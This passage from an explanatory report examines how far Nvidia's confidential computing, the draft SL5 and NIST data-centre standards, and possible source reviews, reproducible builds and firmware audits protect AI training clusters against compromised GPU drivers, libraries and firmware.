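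The protection has grown with each GPU generation. On Hopper, a virtual machine can use eight GPUs, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic too, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after attestation succeeds (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends confidential computing to a whole rack (*Confidential AI Solutions*). Traffic between racks still needs protection when a training run spans more than one.

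This would help against an intruder who had taken over a cloud company's hypervisors, as in the NHN Cloud break-in. It would not help against a malicious cuBLAS, which runs inside the protected virtual machine and works on unencrypted data. The developer also has to trust the rest of Nvidia's software there:

- The GSP firmware and the firmware of the GPU's other security processors
- The kernel module, which negotiates the encryption keys with the GPU
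- The user-space driver and CUDA runtime, which handle the program's data
- Any other Nvidia library that the training process loads

Gu and colleagues tested how well the protection works on one H100. About 8% of the readings they took from the GPU's control registers returned data with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02% with it on. But they found that the driver and the GSP exchanged some information about their commands unencrypted. An attacker who controlled the host could see this information and might be able to make the GPU repeat or skip commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

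Researchers examined six routes by which data travels between the CPU and GPU, but couldn't reach a conclusion about the one CUDA programs use because closed software handles it.

Some AI developers rent whole machines and run their own host software on them. Nvidia describes a version of confidential computing for this arrangement in which the developer's administrators are trusted but the machine's owner is not.

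### What the SL5 Standard and NIST's draft require

Two recent drafts deal with the security of AI data centres. The first is Thiergart and colleagues' preliminary version 0.1, from March 2026. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, they wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, which includes AI companies, data-centre operators and chip providers. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024. The second is a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, published on 27 July 2026 and open for comment until 25 September.

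| Subject | SL5 draft | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | Only manufacturer-signed firmware; the GPU must check it at start-up and support attestation | Names firmware tampering as a major threat and suggests hardware that verifies software before it runs |
| GPU drivers | No specific requirement; general rules on approved software apply | Names drivers as a possible weakness, with no requirement |
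| Proprietary libraries | No mention of CUDA libraries; all code on protected GPUs needs a signature | Warns about mixing proprietary and open-source software, with no requirement |
| Vendor access | Continuous escort for visiting vendors, and a log of what they do | No requirement |

The SL5 draft's strictest rules apply to "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a cluster that hold the most sensitive models. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run there. The wider network must have no outside connections, which would rule out remote maintenance by Nvidia. Before accepting new GPUs, the developer must test a sample to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware and block the host from accessing protected memory.

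Thiergart and colleagues recommend custom development of critical components whose supply-chain risk is unacceptable, which could justify replacing cuBLAS. They don't require developers to review a vendor's source code or obtain reproducible builds, and their firmware rule leaves developers dependent on the manufacturer for every repair.

The signing rule would be hard to apply to Nvidia's current software because cuDNN and the driver can produce GPU code while a program is running, so nobody can test and sign all of it beforehand. A developer would have to produce every GPU kernel in advance or avoid the features that generate code at runtime. Thiergart and colleagues also note that Blackwell relies on the CPU's protections to verify code, whereas they want the GPU to do this independently.

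Guo and Tomlinson analyse threats and suggest solutions, but set no detailed rules. They describe attacks through suppliers, including a malicious package called torchtriton that targeted PyTorch users in 2022, but leave supply chain security to a separate project. None of the suggestions in their draft requires an operator to wait before installing a newly released Nvidia driver.

### What Nvidia would have to provide

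In a confidential source review, Nvidia would show its code to a customer or an independent company that agreed to keep it secret. Microsoft has let governments inspect Windows source code on similar terms since 2003. Reviewers could look for hidden functions in cuBLAS without disassembling it. Such agreements would normally be private, so Nvidia may already have some with large customers without outsiders knowing. Other developers can't rely on a review if they never see the results.

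Reviewers would also need a reproducible build to confirm that Nvidia ships the code it showed them. Nvidia doesn't document one, even for NCCL and the open kernel modules.

Nvidia keeps a partial public record of its releases. Anyone can request a list of entries from its reference service. An IETF page shows examples from the list, including driver 535.104.05 for Hopper GPUs and firmware for network cards and switches, but none for cuBLAS, cuDNN or NCCL. The entries give approved measurements for each version but don't link the version to its source code.

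A stronger record would be a public log that Nvidia could add to but not rewrite. Apple has one for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests on its own servers, and users' devices won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. A similar log for Nvidia's libraries would make it harder to send one company a special version without anyone else noticing, but it wouldn't show that the version everyone received was harmless.

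Independent audits would be most useful for the closed firmware. Gu and colleagues had to infer what the GPU's security processors do from the processors' messages and Nvidia's patents. Nvidia assigned attestation to one processor in a conference talk and to another in its patents. An auditor with the source code could settle such questions. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, has a programme called S.A.F.E. in which security companies review a manufacturer's firmware and publish a short report with the hash of the version they examined. An auditor of GSP firmware would have to check the changes in each new driver release.

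Nvidia has reasons to limit access to its closed code, which contains trade secrets and could leak from a reviewer's computers. Those reasons don't apply to NCCL and the open kernel modules, whose source code is already public. Nvidia could publish everything outsiders need to reproduce the compiled packages for both without revealing more source code.
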